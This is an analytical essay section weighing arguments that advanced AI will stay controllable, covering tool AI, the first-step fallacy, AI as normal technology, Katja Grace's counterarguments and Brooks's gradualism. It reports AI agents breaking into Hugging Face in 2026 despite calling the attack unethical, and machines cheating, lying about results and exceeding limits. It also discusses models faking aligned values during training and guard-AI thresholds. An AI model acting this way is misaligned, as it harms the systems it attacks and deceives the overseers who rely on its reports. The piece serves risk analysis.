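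In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. A forum user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example of a program that is superhuman at a task is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he dislikes that route, he can change the settings and get another. Google Maps has no reason to trick him, because it isn't trying to get him to drive anywhere.

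So far this resembles the calculator argument, but Karnofsky explains why the program is harmless, and his explanation doesn't depend on the program being narrow. He says that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave out the acting, however good the calculating becomes. Karnofsky thought a general system in "tool mode" could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

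His argument holds only if people can separate thinking from acting in a general system and choose to do so. In support, he pointed out that practically all software at the time could run as a tool. He was less confident that intelligence always works by listing and scoring possible actions before taking any.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of rival teams. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories, so the world would need security measures to stop them. This is a good criticism of the institute's plans, but it makes the case for tool AI much less reassuring, because tool AI then protects people only if nobody builds agents.

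Commenters on the original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, found other weaknesses. One wrote that driving directions are probably fine, but that people who follow a complicated plan without understanding it could take over the world on the machine's behalf. Another, a system administrator, said he automates his work by writing a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best way to use its owner's resources will identify itself as one of them.

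The blogger Gwern gives the most detailed reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools commercially, partly because people are slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time each trade takes, speeding up everything else can at most double the speed of trading. Removing the supervisor removes that limit, which is why firms like Knight Capital had so few people in a position to intervene.

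Supervisors can also become a source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games from around 2007, sometimes ones as trivial as a misclick. This counts against Kelly's hope that people and machines will make the best teams.

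Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a machine has to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings that melts an alloy. If it can choose each test, it can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so ten tests are enough. If it only receives results from random settings, it needs to see the settings just below and just above the melting point, which takes about 1,500 tests on average.

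Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, as Gwern acknowledges, and it doesn't show that the agent's advantage is large. Language models are evidence that it may not be, because they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, without taking any actions.

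Eric Drexler developed a more elaborate version of Karnofsky's idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected progress to produce a growing collection of AI services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services. The collection as a whole could become superintelligent without any one agent in charge. Agents would be among the products, but progress wouldn't depend on them, and Drexler thought competition would give people little reason to hand over strategic decisions.

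Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he compared this with what had happened. He thought his model fitted reality quite well, although he had imagined many specialised systems and a single language model had turned out to translate, summarise and write code. He still knew of no persuasive argument for building one powerful agent instead of a group of systems with limited tasks. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He also called language models "far from reassuring" in one respect, because a model with no goals of its own can play the part of a machine with very bad ones.

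*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies want agents because their customers do. It adds that training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not anyone wants that. By 2026 the leading developers were all selling agents, so Karnofsky's argument has done badly as a forecast of how general AI would normally work.

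Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a version in 2025 that allows for this. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes, and answer questions by weighing those theories and giving probabilities. It would have no goals in the world. Besides helping with research, it could check other people's AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

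Choosing that figure would be hard. Suppose agents propose a million actions a day, and the guard allows anything with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. Up to 100 seriously harmful actions could get through every day. With a limit of one in a billion, at most one would get through every 1,000 days, but the guard would need to estimate extremely small probabilities accurately, and it might block much useful work.

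Tool AI is still reasonable to build, and Gwern's argument doesn't show that it would be useless. But someone has to build it and restrain the people who would rather have agents, whereas calculators are safe without that effort.

### A monkey on its way to the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained for decades that AI researchers mistook early successes for progress towards general intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon, since climbing brings the monkey a little nearer but won't get it there.

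On this view, narrow successes don't add up to general intelligence, so we can't judge how close it is from a calculator or a chess program. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed fallacies that make AI seem easier than it is, and the first was treating narrow successes as progress toward general intelligence. The calculator argument assumes nearly the opposite, that machines with one skill are a good guide to machines with nearly all of them.

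The first-step fallacy also counts against some of the alarm about AI. Anyone who concluded from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 or AlphaGo's in 2016 that superintelligence must be near committed the same fallacy. Rodney Brooks explains why people make this mistake in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). If a stranger gives good directions, we assume she also knows how to pay for the bus, and with people such assumptions are usually right. So when a program correctly labels a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume it knows what a Frisbee is. But the programs of 2017 couldn't have answered whether a Frisbee is edible or whether a three-month-old baby could play.

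Mitchell goes further than Brooks. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she argues that Russell's worry relies on an imaginary machine with a person's flexibility and a computer's speed and precision, but no common sense. She thinks human intelligence is too tightly integrated to be split up this way. Emotions, apparent biases and a sense of self may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, and an equally general machine would probably have similar limitations, though she admits she can't prove this.

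She supports this with a question the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked in 1979: "Will a thinking computer be able to add fast?" He answered "perhaps not". Your brain cells do something like complex calculations, but you can't load numbers into them to add up your grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise be unable to use the arithmetic in its own circuits.

This was a remarkably good prediction. GPT-4 was poor at multiplication even though it performed an enormous number of multiplications to produce each word. But a machine can combine broad abilities with fast arithmetic by using a calculator, without access to its own circuits. Ordinary products now have this combination, which Mitchell found so implausible.

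General-purpose language models have weakened other parts of this argument too. Brooks wrote that machine learning needed specially prepared data and a custom design for each new kind of problem. A single model now handles thousands of kinds of problems, and an ordinary chatbot can answer all his questions about Frisbees. Mitchell expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". That prediction looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2019.

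She also expected common sense and social judgment to temper a general machine's pursuit of its objectives. Language models have absorbed a great deal of both, but knowing what people would object to doesn't reliably stop a machine from doing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 described the attack as unethical and mostly carried on.

Brooks's warning about careless generalisation has held up better. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it for language models, reasonably arguing that we are bad at guessing what an AI system can do from what we have just seen it do. A model that wins mathematics medals may still abandon a promising research idea after a few hours. Dreyfus might have said that language models were only a taller tree, and nobody can rule that out. But he thought the early successes lacked breadth, which language models have, so a critic who says this now ought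 to say what is still missing.

Even at its strongest, the argument is about when general AI will arrive. A reader could accept all of it and conclude only that there is more time to prepare.

### Intelligence without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world but deny that it will escape human control. A short notice of the same title from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) highlights their comparison of AI with electricity and their complaint that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

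*AI as Normal Technology* argues that superintelligence distracts from the real issue, which is power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment. An outline reproduced by the blogger Jonathan Stephens calls the idea of superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Much of a system's power depends on what other people allow. A hospital can own a brilliant diagnostic program and still require a doctor to sign every prescription.

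Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Then people slowly adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, since a model's test scores don't show whether anyone will find it useful.

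The premise is that capability leads to power only through adoption, and that people adopt dangerous things slowly enough to stay in charge. This fits calculators fairly well, because a calculator has only as much influence as people give its answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence for slow adoption. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars have been in development for more than 20 years, although they improve through a cycle of practice and feedback much like the one that taught AlphaZero chess in hours. Cars learn more slowly because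 they can't safely fail a million times, as a chess program can.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay and the fullest one, quotes these passages at length. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years of 2025. The group objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may have been slow to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving the hospital. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

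Those figures measure how many people use AI, not how much they let it decide. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still writes the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point with a survey from August 2024. It found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one sitting.

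Its reply on self-driving cars is better. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. So the 20 years that self-driving cars have needed reflect how much data present machines need, not a fixed limit on how fast anything can learn to drive safely. Future machines may need much less data.

The two sides also disagree about tasks at which machines already beat people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that programs are far better than people at chess. But according to the AI Futures Project, they expect this to be limited to simple games with few sources of error, and think that elsewhere AI may not get far beyond the best people. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best that anyone, including a superintelligence, can do is to always predict heads and be right 70% of the time.

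Some important tasks probably are like this. Luck plays a large part in elections, but very little in whether software has a flaw that a hacker can use, and a machine can easily try thousands of attacks. Anyone relying on this argument has to check each task separately, as Benthall recommended, and the reassurance will be weakest for the tasks that matter most to keeping control.

The AI Futures Project answers the claim that superintelligence is incoherent much as Felten answered Kelly. It recommends a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same style of argument as Narayanan and Kapoor to argue that no machine could be larger than a person.

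In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they describe their view as almost a tautology to anyone who shares it. They were surprised that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new readers, and suggested that people persuaded by the model's release might not have understood the thesis. Their reaction is consistent with their view, because a theory about how slowly people adopt inventions shouldn't depend on the quality of one invention. For the same reason, the theory is little help in judging whether any particular machine is safe.

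*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people's reasons for liking a claim have no bearing on whether it is correct. The attack on Hugging Face that July is a more serious problem for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But the attack came mostly from a model that no customer had adopted, so slow adoption couldn't have protected anyone.

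Their argument is stronger as advice. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand failures and attacks from any source. A company with good defences would have been safer from those agents, just as it would be from human burglars. People can also limit what even a very capable machine is allowed to touch, at least until it can find its own way around the limits.

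### Weak goals, or good enough ones

All of this leaves open what a capable machine would try to do. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace looks for gaps in the argument that it would try to do something terrible. She doesn't dismiss the risk, and she says others may already have filled some of the gaps. Two of the gaps matter most here.

The usual argument assumes a machine that always does whatever will best achieve its objective, which would give it reason to seek control of almost everything. No real machine can work like this, because finding the best action every time requires an impossible amount of computing. Grace pictures a spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end. A thermostat that also opens the windows might come next, and much further along would be a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by renovating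 the house, influencing your culture and building a mining empire.

A machine can be useful without being strongly goal-directed. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. Together the rules get the house tidy, but the robot doesn't look for new ways to make houses tidier. She thinks buyers may prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

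Some theorists expect such a machine to become more single-minded over time, because inconsistent preferences are costly. Someone who prefers pears to apples, bananas to pears and apples to bananas will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. A machine that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Grace replies that the attempt can fail. In her example, a machine with circular preferences among four fruits notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

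The other gap Grace identifies concerns the objective itself. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. If you left out only our dislike of boredom, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace says you could call faces fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Leaving out a nose or the dislike of boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they draw from memory or write a list. A machine that learned values from examples might end up with values as close to ours as our neighbours' are, and most of us can live with that much difference.

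So Grace's argument depends on the premise that either people will find it worthwhile to build machines that pursue goals only weakly, or machines will learn goals close enough to ours. The calculator argument contains no premise about goals.

She raises the best-known objection to the second premise herself. Training might produce a machine that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act on different ones. Training would appear to have succeeded, but the machine's real values could be almost anything. Her estimate that learned values would be close to ours applies only if training doesn't produce machines like this, and she doesn't claim to know how likely that is.

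The comparison with faces also has a problem, because a program that generates faces produces typical ones, while a planner searches for the plan that scores highest. Suppose a machine judges 99.9% of plans as we would, and the other 0.1% are terrible plans that it mistakenly rates above all the rest. If it picked a plan at random, it would pick a terrible one once in 1,000 times, a rare failure comparable to the one face Grace remembers that was neon green goo. But if it considers 10,000 plans and picks the one it rates highest, the chance that they include at least one terrible plan is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, and in that case it will choose a terrible plan. The adversaries that beat KataGo exploited its rare mistakes in much the same way.

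This suggests that Grace's two premises work best together. Approximately correct values are much more dangerous in a machine that searches very hard than in one that doesn't, like the robot with its list of rules.

The agents of 2026 fall somewhere in the middle of Grace's spectrum. She wrote that if she was right about weak goals, AI systems would behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable and would rarely do anything shocking. OpenAI's agents did something shocking, and they found strange new routes to their objective, which her household robot never would. But they weren't relentless maximisers, since some sacrificed their own tasks for the group. Grace said the danger depends on how strongly machines pursue goals and how far those goals are from ours. Both are matters of degree, and neither is understood well enough to justify confidence on either side.

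### Grumpy machines first

Brooks has a reason for calm that doesn't depend on what AI will eventually be able to do. In his 2017 essay, he complains that people who predict disaster are like Hollywood screenwriters, who take the present world and change one thing. In *Bicentennial Man*, for example, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Brooks thinks superintelligence can't arrive in a world otherwise like ours. He expects less intelligent and less belligerent machines to come before any that want to get rid of us, and merely grumpy, annoying or arrogant ones to come before those. By then, people will have plenty of experience and will have changed both the machines and the world around them.

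The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes this passage in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) and concludes that we will see any new security risks coming "long before they get here". He had just signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He explained that he didn't expect extinction, only something serious enough to deserve similar attention.

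The argument holds only if machines improve gradually, the weaker ones misbehave in ways that people notice, and people respond in time.

Brooks has some evidence that improvement is gradual. He recalls that the storage on a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because nobody needed to carry more music. Physical equipment changes even more slowly. Factories still use a type of controller that dates from 1968, and one big manufacturer of these controllers told Brooks that it aims for three software upgrades every 20 years.

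But as Brooks says, software companies can release new versions almost hourly at practically no cost, and an agent that works through the internet doesn't have to wait for factories. Gradual change can also be fast. The AI Futures Project expects no sudden jump in AI's abilities, and compares its forecast to Mount Everest, whose slope is also continuous but still bad for skiing. Suppose that a machine capable of a disaster is 16 times as capable, on some measure, as one that causes minor trouble. The gap is four doublings, so people have eight years between the warning and the danger if capability doubles every two years, but only 16 months if it doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons have done recently.

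It is less certain whether weaker machines will reveal the problem. A series of improving agents like the one in the off-switch example would show no grumpiness until one of them was likely to win. But real agents, unlike these, sometimes misjudge their chances. The machines of 2026 have cheated, lied about their results and broken into computers when it gained them nothing, much as Brooks predicted. On this point, the record so far supports his view more than the view that a catastrophe would come without warning.

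People's response has been mixed. Knight Capital and OpenAI both missed early signs of trouble, but by September 2026 OpenAI was cancelling the release of a model that didn't stay within its limits. Brooks can fairly count that as the kind of adjustment he meant. But his argument depends on people heeding early warnings, so anyone relying on it should have been paying close attention that summer.
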